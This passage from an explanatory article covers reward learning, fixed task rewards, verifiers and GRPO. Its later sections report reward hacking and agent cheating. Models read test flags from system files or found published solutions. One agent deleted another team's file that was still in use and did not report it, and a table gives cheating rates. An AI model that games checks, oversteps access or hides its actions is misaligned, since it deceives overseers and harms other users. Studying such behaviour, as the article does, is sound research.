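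The feasible set is unbounded, so they have to average over a bounded part of it. Limiting every reward to between −1 and 1 looks neutral, but it gives some expert policies more weight than others. They instead limit the values of states and the gaps between the values of actions, so that every policy the expert might have shown gets equal weight. The averages then have simple formulas:

| Assumed expert | Centroid, after rescaling |
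|---|---|
| Optimal | 1 for the expert's action in each visited state, 0 for other actions there |
| Maximum causal entropy | $\log \pi_E(a \mid s)$ |
| Boltzmann | $\log\big(\pi_E(a \mid s) / \max_b \pi_E(b \mid s)\big)$ |

The first two are the trivial rewards that restate the expert's behaviour. They are easy to estimate from recordings alone, and they lead to an optimal policy in the original environment if the model of the expert is right. In a new environment, they reward the agent for repeating the expert's actions, even if those actions now have different effects.

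That works in the slippery and trapdoor versions of the A–B–G example, where going right is still best. It fails if the two commands are swapped at A, so that "right" keeps the agent there and "stay" moves it to B. The centroid for an optimal expert gives a reward of 1 every time the agent chooses "right" at A. Choosing "right" forever is worth 10, while moving to B and then to G is worth only 0.9, so the agent never leaves A.

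Lazzati and Metelli ran a similar test on a grid of 100 cells. They reversed the effect of the arrow commands, changed the starting cell and discount factor, and in some cases made certain cells off limits. Agents following the resulting policies mostly tried to replay the expert's commands. The simulations don't measure whether this behaviour serves the expert's real aims. The centroid is a reasonable compromise if nothing else is known about the reward, but it doesn't distinguish the expert's goal from the method used to reach it.

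### Moving the walls, the legs and the goals

The best-known early evidence for transfer comes from AIRL, an adversarial method that learns a reward alongside a shaping term. Fu and colleagues first tested transfer by changing the walls of a small maze, so that the agent had to go round a wall on the left during training but on the right in the test. Only the version of AIRL whose reward depended on the state alone reached the goal consistently. Rewards that could also depend on the action encouraged the agent to take the old, now-blocked route.

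They then trained a simulated four-legged robot to run, and shrank and disabled its two front legs for the test. A new policy trained on AIRL's state-only reward learned to turn round and crawl with the back legs. It scored 130.3, compared with 315.5 for a policy trained on the true reward and −58.8 for a policy that GAIL had trained on the undamaged robot. The learned reward was useful for training the altered robot, but far less so than the true reward.

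Restricting the learned reward to states hurts performance when the true reward also depends on actions. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, the state-only version scored 892 in the original environment, while the version that could use actions scored 1,840. A designer therefore needs some idea of the true reward's form before choosing this restriction.

In *BC-IRL*, Szot, Zhang and colleagues (2023) kept the dynamics the same and changed the starting positions and goals. They argue that methods like AIRL learn to give high rewards near the demonstrations and low rewards everywhere else, which offers little guidance to an agent that starts somewhere new. BC-IRL instead updates a policy using the current reward, measures how closely the policy's actions match the expert's, and adjusts the reward so that the next policy update brings them closer.

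In one task, a point had to reach the centre of a square, and the four demonstrations formed an X. AIRL learned an X-shaped reward, while BC-IRL learned one that rose smoothly towards the centre from every direction. With new starting positions, policies trained on BC-IRL's reward ended at an average squared distance of 0.04 from the goal, compared with 0.53 for AIRL. AIRL's reward was highest near the goal but made the goal hard to find, and its figure fell to 0.08 after three times as much training.

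In a harder task, a robot arm had to reach goals inside a cube. The demonstrations used a cube with sides of 0.2 metres, and the tests used larger cubes. The table shows the percentage of successful attempts.

| Side of test cube | New policy, BC-IRL reward | New policy, AIRL reward | Old AIRL policy | Cloned policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 100 | 96 | 89 | 86 |
| 0.40 m | 100 | 94 | 57 | 56 |
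| 0.55 m | 76 | 34 | 38 | 35 |

In the middle row, both learned rewards are far more useful than the old policies. In the last row, AIRL's reward is no better than reusing its policy. The comparison also favours the rewards, because only the new policies were trained in the test setting.

### Training again from scratch

A learned reward can fail even if the environment doesn't change. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) froze a learned reward and used it to train a new, randomly initialized policy in the same environment. Most studies test only the policy that trained alongside the reward, which gives little evidence about whether the reward would work for a different policy.

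They learned the rewards from comparisons between pairs of short recordings, not from demonstrations, and simulated the answers using the true reward. On HalfCheetah, they varied how long the original policy trained while the reward was being learned, from 1 million to 8 million steps, with the number of comparisons fixed. Longer training improved the original policy but made the new policies worse, probably because a well-trained policy produces mostly good behaviour, so few comparisons involve the clumsy behaviour that every new policy starts with. This didn't happen in a simple grid world, so the effect depends on the task.

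The learned reward failed in a different way in a second grid world, where the agent had to stay in one of two connected rooms. The original policies rarely visited the other room, so the reward network had little data from there and sometimes gave it high rewards by accident. Some new policies sought these rewards and scored close to zero. Averaging five reward networks removed the failures, because accidental high rewards in one network rarely coincided with those in the others. Averaging made almost no difference to the original policies, so the usual test would not have shown the benefit.

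IRL could easily have the same problem, since expert demonstrations contain even less bad behaviour. Szot and colleagues give a direct example, in which the task is to move a point to the centre. Guided cost learning, an earlier IRL method, trained a policy that reached the goal almost exactly. When they trained a new policy on the same reward, with the same starting positions, it ended at an average squared distance of 2.07 from the centre. With AIRL, the original and new policies both ended at 0.08, but results were much worse once the starting positions changed.

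## Assuming the task reward instead of learning it

Every IRL method rules out most reward functions before using any demonstrations, because too many reward functions fit the demonstrations alone. A designer who writes a task-specific reward rules out all but one.

### From any reward to a single one

The table shows how much has to be learned from the demonstrations as the assumptions about the reward get stronger, for an environment with 100 states and 5 actions.

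| What the designer assumes | What is left to infer |
|---|---|
| The reward is any function of state and action | 500 numbers |
| It depends on the state only | 100 numbers |
| It is a weighted sum of 10 known features | 10 weights |
| It is 1 for reaching one of 10 listed goals | One choice out of 10 |
| It is the reward the designer wrote | Nothing |

Each row leaves less to infer but adds an assumption that the designer could get wrong. In the A–B–G example, assuming that the reward depends only on the state was enough to make an expert who wants to reach the goal look like one who dislikes walking.

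Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a standard way of training chatbots, doesn't fit neatly into the table because its main assumption is about people. A person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. A neural network then learns a score $r$ for each response, on the assumption that

$$P(\text{the person picks } y_1 \text{ over } y_2) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(y_1)-r(y_2))}}.$$

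A response that scores 1 point higher should win 73 percent of the time, and one that scores 2 points higher should win 88 percent. The network can represent a wide range of scores, but the method assumes that people's choices follow this formula and that one set of scores describes everyone. It also needs a rejected response for every preferred one, which ordinary demonstrations don't provide. The comparisons can't be used to detect a constant added to the scores of all responses to the same prompt, but this is harmless because the chatbot doesn't choose its prompts.

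In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) count RLHF as a form of IRL and argue that all successful IRL methods rely on "strong structural assumptions". Maximum entropy methods assume a noisily optimal expert, adversarial methods assume that a classifier can tell the expert from the learner, and RLHF assumes access to pairs of better and worse behaviour. Shenfeld and colleagues write that without such assumptions, IRL is either ill-posed or too resource-intensive to be practical. They use this argument to motivate self-distillation, which trains a language model on demonstrations without inferring an explicit reward.

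They are right that assumptions are needed, but they slightly overstate what those assumptions achieve. They say the assumptions make the reward identifiable, but assuming a noisily optimal expert still leaves one free number per state. Fixing those numbers requires something more, such as an anchor action or a short list of features.

### Inferring a goal from a list

A list of possible goals makes inference much easier. Suppose a kitchen robot knows ten dishes and considers them equally likely. It watches a cook, and each step it sees is three times as likely if the cook is making risotto as it is for any of the other nine dishes. After $n$ steps, the probability of risotto is

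$$\frac{3^n}{3^n+9}.$$

This gives 0.25 after one step, 0.5 after two, 0.75 after three and 0.9 after four. After five steps it is 243/252, or 0.96.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues used lists of 3 to 20 goals, where each goal amounts to a reward for reaching one outcome. Their largest problem had 20 possible attacks on a computer network and about $10^{30}$ states. After seeing three quarters of a recording, their method ranked the true goal first 87 percent of the time. Bayesian IRL with the same list did so 5 percent of the time, no better than guessing, because its planning had not converged after 250,000 iterations. Inference can therefore require a lot of computation even with a short list, if the algorithm still has to plan over the whole environment for each goal. In the smallest problem, with 125 states, Bayesian IRL was faster than their method and, after three quarters of the recording,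 more accurate.

The kitchen robot's calculation would be the same if the cook were making an eleventh dish that starts with the same five steps as risotto. The formula only compares the listed dishes with one another, so the robot would be 96 percent sure of the wrong dish. More data wouldn't necessarily help. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (2006) shows that when the truth is not among the candidates, belief still concentrates on the candidates closest to it in Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much less probable a candidate makes the data, on average, than the truth does. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives the example of an agent who thinks that either A or B must be true, when the truth is C. The agent becomes certain of whichever is closer to C.

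*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) proposed a partial remedy. In one example, a person pushes a robot arm down to keep a cup close to the table, but the robot's list of features doesn't include height above the table. A standard learner would take the push as evidence about some feature it does know. The paper's learner also estimates the rationality coefficient $\beta$. A low estimate means that the person's behaviour looks nearly random under every candidate reward, which is a sign that the right reward may be missing.

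The check fails if a wrong candidate explains the behaviour fairly well, as risotto does for the cook's first five steps. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often with richer sets of candidates. Their experiments covered only motion planning with a few features.

Another option is to leave the list open. In *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), a language model proposes possible dishes based on what the cook says and does, and revises them after every action. When several remain plausible, the robot can ask a question, such as whether the cook wants red or white sauce. It asks only if its uncertainty outweighs a penalty for interrupting, which is highest just after the previous question. In cooking tasks, most of them simulated, the system made fewer mistakes than methods that used only actions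 or only language. The system can still miss a dish if the language model never proposes it.

Assuming a fixed reward means considering only one candidate. That candidate has probability 1 from the start, so no demonstration can make it less probable. A designer who has some demonstrations could still use the test of Bobu and colleagues to check whether the expert looks better than random under the chosen reward.

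### Goals, sums and verifiers

The simplest fixed reward is a *goal indicator*, which is 1 when the agent reaches the goal and 0 otherwise. In *Reverse Curriculum Generation for Reinforcement Learning*, Florensa, Held and colleagues (2017) point out that if the run ends at the goal and there is no discounting, the expected return equals the probability of success. A common variant gives −1 for every step until the agent reaches the goal, which also favours speed.

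Rewarding success requires a way to detect it. A simulator can check whether a block is within 5 centimetres of its target. On real robots, a person may press a key, or a classifier may judge the camera image. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) gives the example of HIL-SERL, a robot training system that uses a small image classifier to detect success. The designer still defines what counts as success, but the classifier is a trained model and can be wrong.

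*Hand-shaped sums* add terms for progress and style. Lei, Li and colleagues (2025), in *RL-100*, had a robot push a T-shaped block into a target position, with this reward at each step:

$$r = \big(e^{-3e}-1\big) + r_{\text{static}} - 5\,\lVert a_t - a_{t-1}\rVert^2.$$

Here $e$ is the block's distance from the target pose, $r_{\text{static}}$ is −1 if the block has barely moved and 0 otherwise, and the last term penalises jerky actions. If $e$ is 0.5, the block is stationary and the action changes by 0.2, the reward is −0.78 − 1 − 0.2 = −1.98. The designer has to choose the constants 3, 1 and 5 and the threshold for "barely moved", and each choice affects what the robot learns. *Hindsight Experience Replay* (Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier project that needed five carefully weighted terms to teach a robot to put one brick on another.

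Such sums can also lead the agent to the wrong place. Florensa and colleagues describe a robot arm that has to put a ring on a peg. If the reward increases as the ring gets closer to the bottom of the peg, the arm learns to put the ring on the table beside the peg, because lifting the ring over the top would first increase the distance.

Vasan, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Sparse Rewards for Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning*, measured the trade-off on a simulated two-joint arm, with 30 training runs per reward. A reward based on distance to the target led to faster learning. But after training, the policies given a reward of −1 per step reached the target about three times as fast on the easy version of the task and twice as fast on the hard one. On the hard version, they also scored higher on the distance-based reward than the policies trained on it.

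Potential shaping is a safer way to add hints because it leaves the best policy unchanged. This property prevents IRL from identifying a reward, but it is useful to a designer who already has one. *Beyond Pixels* (2026) adds $\gamma\phi(s')-\phi(s)$ to a robot's success signal, where $\phi$ estimates progress. This is the earlier formula with the sign of the potential reversed. In the A–B–G example, let $\phi$ be 0.9 at A, 1 at B and 0 at G. Going right then earns 0 in both states, while staying earns −0.09 at A and −0.1 at B. The agent can see which action is better after a single step, without first reaching the goal. A poor choice of $\phi$ can still slow learning.

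For language models, the usual fixed reward comes from a *verifier*, such as a test suite, a proof checker or a program that compares an answer with the known solution. *Discounted Beta-Bernoulli Reward Estimation for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) defines the typical reward as 1 if the response contains the correct answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek made the approach prominent with its R1 model. According to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* (2025), DeepSeek rewarded R1 for correct answers instead of teaching it to follow human-selected reasoning examples.

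### One update with a verifier

*DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), the method behind R1. Many reinforcement learning algorithms train a second network to estimate how well the policy should expect to do, so that they can tell whether a result was better or worse than usual. GRPO saves memory by comparing several answers to the same question instead. If answer $i$ gets reward $r_i$, its *advantage* is

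$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)},$$

where the mean and standard deviation are over the group. One update might go like this:

1. The model writes eight answers to a mathematics problem.
2. The verifier marks two of them correct, so the rewards are two ones and six zeros.
3. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. Each correct answer has an advantage of 0.75/0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong answer has −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.
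4. Training makes every token (a word or piece of a word) in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

A limit prevents the model from changing too much in response to one group. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) gives the quantity to maximise as the average over the group of

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big),$$

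minus a penalty for drifting away from the original model. The ratio $\rho_i$ is the answer's probability under the updated model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, there is no further gain from making a correct answer more than 20 percent likelier, or from making a wrong one more than 20 percent less likely.

The advantage is the same for all tokens in an answer. Training on a correct answer that contains a muddled step therefore reinforces that step too, and only comparisons over many answers can separate good steps from bad ones.

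If only one of the eight answers were correct, its advantage would be 2.65, so dividing by the standard deviation gives rare successes extra weight. *VERPO* (2026) omits the division, so the two correct answers in the example would get +0.75 and the wrong ones −0.25. In both versions, if all eight answers are wrong, their advantages are zero, so the group contributes nothing to the reward-driven part of the update.

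### What demonstrations do once the reward is fixed

When the reward is known, demonstrations are still useful for finding behaviour that earns it. They can initialise the policy, guide exploration, or supply starting states for training.

Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017) tried all three in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, using a simulated robot arm that had to stack blocks. They recorded 100 demonstrations in virtual reality and stored them separately from the robot's own experience, and every update trained on some of both. An extra cloning term pulled the policy towards the demonstrator's action only where that action had a higher learned value than the policy's own, which let the robot improve on the demonstrator. In a second version, some practice runs also started from states in the demonstrations.

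The "sparse" reward was 1 only when every block was in place, while the "step" reward increased with each correctly placed block. The table gives success rates in percent. A dash means the researchers reported no figure.

| Blocks and reward | Combined method | With demonstration starts | Cloning only | RL without demonstrations | Cloning, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, sparse | 99 | 97 | 65 | 0 | 65 |
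| 3, sparse | 99 | 89 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 4, sparse | 1 | 54 | – | – | – |
| 4, step | 91 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5, step | 49 | 50 | – | – | – |
| 6, step | 4 | 32 | – | – | – |

Cloning followed by reinforcement learning did no better than cloning alone. The policy was well trained at the start of reinforcement learning, but the network that estimated action values wasn't, and its bad estimates destroyed the policy in the first round of training. Starting episodes from demonstration states helped most with the tallest towers. Small differences in the results for four or more blocks mean little because those figures come from only one or two training runs.

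The designer's step reward also caused a problem that the demonstrations helped overcome. Without the cloning term, a robot stacking four blocks learned to add one block and then stop, because continuing risked knocking over blocks that already earned reward.

Results on real robots are now much better. Lei and colleagues trained robots on eight tasks, including folding towels, pouring and loading an orange juicer. For seven of the tasks, a person pressed a key to give a reward of 1 for success, and small penalties discouraged slow or jerky movement. The robots first learned to imitate about 115 demonstrations per task. The two imitation-only baselines succeeded in 45.3 and 67.8 percent of attempts on average. Reinforcement learning on batches of the robot's recorded attempts raised the average success rate to 91.8 percent, and a final stage of live practice raised it to 100 percent, with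 at least 50 test attempts per task.

The robot also became faster than the expert who recorded the demonstrations, pushing the T-shaped block into place 20 times in the time the expert took to do it 17 times. Imitation alone doesn't train a policy to exceed the expert's speed. The comparison with imitation is uneven, though, because reinforcement learning added roughly 1,000 practice attempts per task.

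AutoSERL, the system Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) present in *One Demonstration Is Enough for Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, needs only one demonstration. It compares the robot's position with a section of the demonstrated path, and shifts that section forward over time. If the robot strays more than 2 centimetres from the section, AutoSERL moves it back to the nearest point, unless that would mean going backwards. If the robot gets stuck near the object, AutoSERL returns it to a safe point and replays part of the demonstration. AutoSERL stops intervening once the robot completes the task with fewer than ten interventions.

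AutoSERL succeeded in all 50 test attempts on each of six tasks. The table compares it with SERL, a similar system that had 20 demonstrations but no interventions, and with HIL-SERL, in which a person watches the robot and corrects it during training.

| Task | AutoSERL training, minutes | SERL successes out of 50 in the same time | Cloning successes out of 50 | Minutes for HIL-SERL to reach 50 out of 50 |
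|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a USB plug | 8 | 20 | 5 | 6 |
| Insert a power plug | 8 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| Hang up a clothes hanger | 33 | 0 | 37 | 48 |
| Hang up a correction tape | 25 | 6 | 38 | 60 |
| Hang up a spoon | 35 | 0 | 0 | 70 |
| Open a drawer | 45 | 0 | 35 | 45 |

AutoSERL and SERL used the same kind of binary reward, so the reward doesn't explain the difference between 0 and 50 successes. The difference comes from how each system uses demonstrations to get the robot to the reward. This may also help explain why RLPD, which had demonstrations but nothing to steer the robot back on course, scored zero on every real task in Han and colleagues' comparison with a learned reward.

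The AutoSERL policy did more than copy the demonstration. In one case, it inserted the plug in 54 steps, while the demonstration took 99. But the objects were always in the same place in these tests. Liu and colleagues varied the starting position only for the power plug, by up to 3 centimetres. They also warn that a single demonstration can't show how to recover from many different kinds of failure.

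### Why a fixed reward trains more easily

A fixed reward gives the policy a stationary target. GAIL's reward for an action changes as the discriminator adapts to the learner, while a goal indicator gives the same reward in every round. Old experience also stays usable because its recorded rewards are still correct.

Assuming the reward also avoids the inner-loop problem, because the designer has only one reinforcement learning problem to solve. And if a program can check success, feedback takes little human effort. For example, a computer can check eight answers to each of 10,000 mathematics problems, or 80,000 answers in total, with no human labels beyond the original solutions. This advantage is smaller in robotics. Lei and colleagues collected about 7,000 practice attempts over 85 hours, and a person had to judge success in most of them.

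A fixed reward removes one source of instability, which is a real advantage over adversarial training, but training can still be unstable because the policy changes the data it learns from and the estimates of future reward lag behind. Vasan and colleagues found that learning curves varied more from run to run with the simple reward of −1 per step than with the distance-based one. AutoSERL reached 100 percent success or close to it on the power plug task with all five random seeds. But when Liu and colleagues left the interventions on throughout training for the drawer task, performance peaked after about 19,500 steps and then declined.

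### Rewards too sparse to find

An agent learns nothing from a binary reward until it succeeds, which is the main weakness of such rewards. Andrychowicz and colleagues illustrate this with a row of $n$ switches. The agent flips one switch at a time and gets −1 per step until the row matches a target pattern. With 40 switches there are about a trillion patterns, so an agent that explores at random will practically never find the right one. In their experiments, a standard algorithm solved the task only with 13 or fewer switches.

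Their solution, hindsight experience replay, stores each failed run a second time as if its final pattern had been the target. The run then counts as a success and shows the agent how to reach that pattern. With this change, the same algorithm could handle 50 switches. The method requires a known reward, because the program has to recalculate it for the new goal. It also doesn't help if the agent never gets near the interesting outcomes. Nair and colleagues found that an agent trained this way always failed to lift a block to a target in the air, since random movements almost never grasp the block.

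GRPO has the same problem. If a model solves a problem 1 percent of the time, the chance that all eight answers are wrong is $0.99^8$, or 92 percent, so most groups provide no training signal. A problem that it solves 99 percent of the time is just as uninformative. Training works best on problems that the model solves only some of the time.

Florensa and colleagues apply this idea to starting positions. Their robot first practises from states close to the goal. It then makes short random movements from those states to reach new states slightly further away, and the algorithm keeps the states from which the robot succeeds sometimes but not always. The method needs only one example of the finished task, not demonstrations. However, researchers must be able to place the robot in any state, which usually means using a simulator. Random movements must also be able to take the robot from the goal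 back to the normal starting positions.

Designers can test before training whether a reward is too sparse. Vasan and colleagues found that how often an untrained policy reaches the goal by accident predicts well whether learning will succeed. As a rule of thumb, they looked for at least 10 successes in 20,000 steps, and adjusted the time limit for each attempt until they got them. Four different real robots then learned to reach goals using camera images within two to three hours, with no demonstrations and a reward of −1 per step.

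If accidental success is too rare for a robot to learn from the task reward alone, adding a learned estimate of progress can help. *DenseReward* (2026) added one to a task-completion reward on a real robot. Success rose from 60 to 80 percent at stacking cups after about 20 practice runs, and from 40 to 70 percent at putting a ball in a basket after about 10. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) learned its estimate from robots' own successful and failed attempts instead of from experts, and reports that it raised overall success rates by 20 to 26 percent over the starting policies. But using a learned estimate brings back some of the risk of a learned reward. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* warns that inaccurate estimates can lead a robot to states that look like success but aren't.

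None of these techniques helps when nobody can write a program to check success. A program can test whether a plug is in its socket or a proof is valid, but no such test exists for driving well, Abbeel and Ng's example. A designer could instead reward arriving without a collision, which is easy to compute but leaves out most of what a passenger cares about.

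## What a policy trained on a fixed task reward can be trusted to do

A policy trained on a fixed reward can be trusted only to score well on that reward as written, under conditions like those of its training. Even this is known only within a margin of error. AutoSERL's robot inserted a USB plug in all 50 test attempts, but a robot that fails 5.8 percent of the time would still have a 1 in 20 chance of 50 successes in a row. The socket stayed in the same place throughout, so the test is weak evidence of how the robot would perform with the socket elsewhere.

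Users usually want to rely on more than this. They expect the policy to respect concerns that nobody wrote down, to have finished the job if it passes the check, and to pursue the same goal in new surroundings.

### A vase on the shortest route

Suppose a robot that delivers parcels inside a house gets a reward of 10 for each delivery and −1 for each step. The shortest route takes 4 steps and knocks over a vase, while the route around the vase takes 6. The first route returns 10 − 4 = 6 and the second returns 10 − 6 = 4, so a well-trained policy knocks over the vase every time. More training makes this outcome more certain, since only a poorly trained policy would miss the shorter route.

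The policy does this even though every demonstrator walked round the vase. If the designer uses the demonstrations only to initialise the policy, the robot may avoid the vase at first, but it will then find the shorter route through reinforcement learning and gain 2. The designer could easily mistake the higher return for progress. The robot of Lei and colleagues really did improve on the expert when it pushed its block into place faster, but a designer can't tell the two cases apart from the return alone.

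The missing term matters only where the task conflicts with the omitted concern, so a designer who tests only in houses where the vase stands away from the shortest route won't notice the omission. Adding a penalty for breaking the vase solves the problem if the penalty is large enough. A penalty of 3 saves the vase here, because the short route then returns only 3, less than the detour. In a house where the detour takes five extra steps, it returns only 1, so the robot breaks the vase again. The demonstrators' detour is evidence of how large the penalty should be, and methods that combine reward learning with an assumed task reward can use it.

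Software agents make the same kind of mistake. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test by the AI security company Gray Swan in which an agent had to free up space in a build cache that several teams shared. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this.

### When a better score means a worse result

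*Reward hacking* means scoring highly on the reward as written without doing what its designer wanted. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. Let $J_1(\pi)$ be a policy's expected return under the written reward and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under the true one. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ such that

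$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then raises the written return and lowers the true one. For example, if the true reward subtracts 20 for the vase, switching from the safe delivery route to the short one raises the written return from 4 to 6 and lowers the true return from 4 to −14.

A reward that leaves something out isn't always hackable. Skalse and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that decides which of three rooms to clean. The table lists the rooms' values in the order attic, bedroom, kitchen.

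| True values | Written values | Hackable? | Choice the written reward gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No | None |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes | Attic alone over bedroom and kitchen |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No | None |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes | Attic and bedroom over kitchen alone |

Roughly, leaving things out of a reward is safe if together they matter no more than the least important thing it includes. A designer can't check this without knowing how much the omitted things matter.

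The two safe cases also depend on the robot either cleaning a room or leaving it, rather than choosing at random. In the first row of the table, suppose one policy cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 percent of the time. The first policy has the higher expected written reward, 0.5 to 0.4, but the second has the higher expected true reward, 1.4 to 0.5.

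Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including stochastic ones, two rewards are unhackable (no change of policy raises the return under one and lowers it under the other) only if they rank every policy in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. The proof uses the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state. If two such sums rank policies differently and neither is constant, some change in those frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other. A policy that gives every action some probability in every state can be changed slightly in any direction the dynamics allow. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal for the written reward doesn't remove the problem, because that set also contains policies with room for small changes in every such direction.

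Two rewards rank all policies identically only if they differ by no more than shaping, redistribution over next states and positive scaling. A delivery reward that ignores the vase differs from the true reward by more than that, and so will nearly every reward an algorithm infers from real demonstrations. Skalse and colleagues conclude that a reward for a narrow task is always hackable with respect to broad human values, and that learned rewards are almost certainly hackable too. They recommend using a learned reward to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating the policy itself before deployment.

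They also concede that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of policies even if training would never produce either. An agent learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change instead, which would score badly on the written reward and very well on the true one. This remote possibility is enough to make the rewards hackable, so hackability doesn't mean that hacking will occur. In experiments by Pan and colleagues, which the paper cites, optimising a deliberately flawed reward led to hacking in five of nine settings. In some experiments the written and true scores rose together for a while before the true score collapsed, so good results early in training can be misleading.

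*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a definition that is closer to what a user would call a failure. It starts from a base policy, such as typical human driving, and requires the written reward to correlate with the true one over the base policy's behaviour. Hacking occurs when the trained policy earns less true reward than the base policy did:

$$J_{\text{true}}(\pi) < J_{\text{true}}(\pi_{\text{base}}).$$

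In one traffic example, higher average speed was associated with shorter commutes under human driving, but a policy trained to raise average speed earned a lower true reward than human drivers did.

The vase example shows how little such a correlation can guarantee. No demonstrator broke the vase, so the written and true rewards agree on every step they took, and the correlation is perfect. The trained policy still gets −14 where the demonstrators get 4. Demonstrations of good behaviour contain no data on how the two rewards compare when something goes wrong, and an optimiser can still reach those situations.

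### Tests that reject good work and accept bad

A check can also measure the right thing badly. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues from 12 Python projects, has been a standard test of coding models. The model changes the code based on a description of an issue, and a set of tests checks whether the change works. The benchmark is used to evaluate models, not train them, but a test suite used as a training reward can have the same faults.

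Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* gives an earlier estimate of 5 to 10 percent for the benchmark's error rate, even though three annotators had reviewed every problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a review of 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers examined each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 82, which is 59.4 percent of those reviewed and 16 percent of the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose problems that a strong model was failing, where flawed tests are likely to be common, so the 59.4 percent doesn't apply to the other 362.

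In 35.5 percent of the audited problems, the tests required details of the solution that didn't matter. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description, so a programmer who fixes the issue but names the function anything else fails before the tests run. In another 18.8 percent, the tests checked for features that weren't in the description.

Such a fault does more damage in training than in measurement. Suppose a model writes eight fixes, four of them are correct, and only one of those passes because it uses the name the tests require. GRPO, which compares answers within a group, gives that fix an advantage of +2.65 and the other seven −0.38. Training then makes the other three correct fixes less likely, along with the four wrong ones. The model can improve its score by learning to guess hidden names, which doesn't help anyone fix a real bug.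 Memorized details can help it guess. On one problem, GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the software version that introduced a parameter the tests required but the description didn't explicitly mention.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, then withdrew the recommendation after auditing that one too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30 percent of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some tests are too strict, and others are so weak that incomplete fixes pass. Human reviewers flagged 9.4 percent of tasks for weak tests, while AI agents flagged 4.1 percent. The best models already pass 80.3 percent of the 731 public tasks. If 30 percent are broken, the tasks these models pass must include broken ones that make up at least 10 percent of the benchmark.

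Code that passes good tests may still not be what the user wants. The evaluation group METR (2026) asked maintainers of three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review AI-written changes, and found that they would not merge many that passed the tests. A maintainer can reject a working change because it is badly written, so the rejections don't measure how many fixes were wrong. But projects also need code that others can maintain, which the tests don't measure.

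When a weak check is the reward, the policy has a reason to look for its weaknesses. The probability that a passing result is real depends on how often the agent solves the task and how often it passes by cheating:

$$P(\text{solved} \mid \text{passed}) = \frac{\text{rate of real solutions}}{\text{rate of real solutions} + \text{rate of cheated passes}}.$$

In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) audited 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks that required finding a hidden piece of text called a flag. On average, models passed 41.5 percent of the time but actually solved the task only 26.1 percent of the time, so 63 percent of passes were real. In the rest, the models found published solutions on the internet or read the flag from the test system's files.

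Telling the models not to cheat helped, but not enough. The strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviours and threatened automatic failure, cut the rate of cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 percent. Eight models still got passes by cheating, and in four models the instructions increased cheating in some cases. Cheating also shifted from searching the web towards probing the test system.

Hard problems are especially risky in training because GRPO reinforces a cheat most strongly when no honest attempt succeeds. If one of eight attempts passes by cheating and the rest fail, the cheat gets an advantage of +2.65, compared with +0.77 if four honest attempts also pass.

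### How often current agents cheat

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes the share of runs in which an agent cheats, averaged over 25 scenarios. According to Faisal, the scenarios cover 11 environments, with five repetitions of each variant. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scorer, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. The table gives some results from late 2026.

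| Model | Runs with cheating, percent |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6 |
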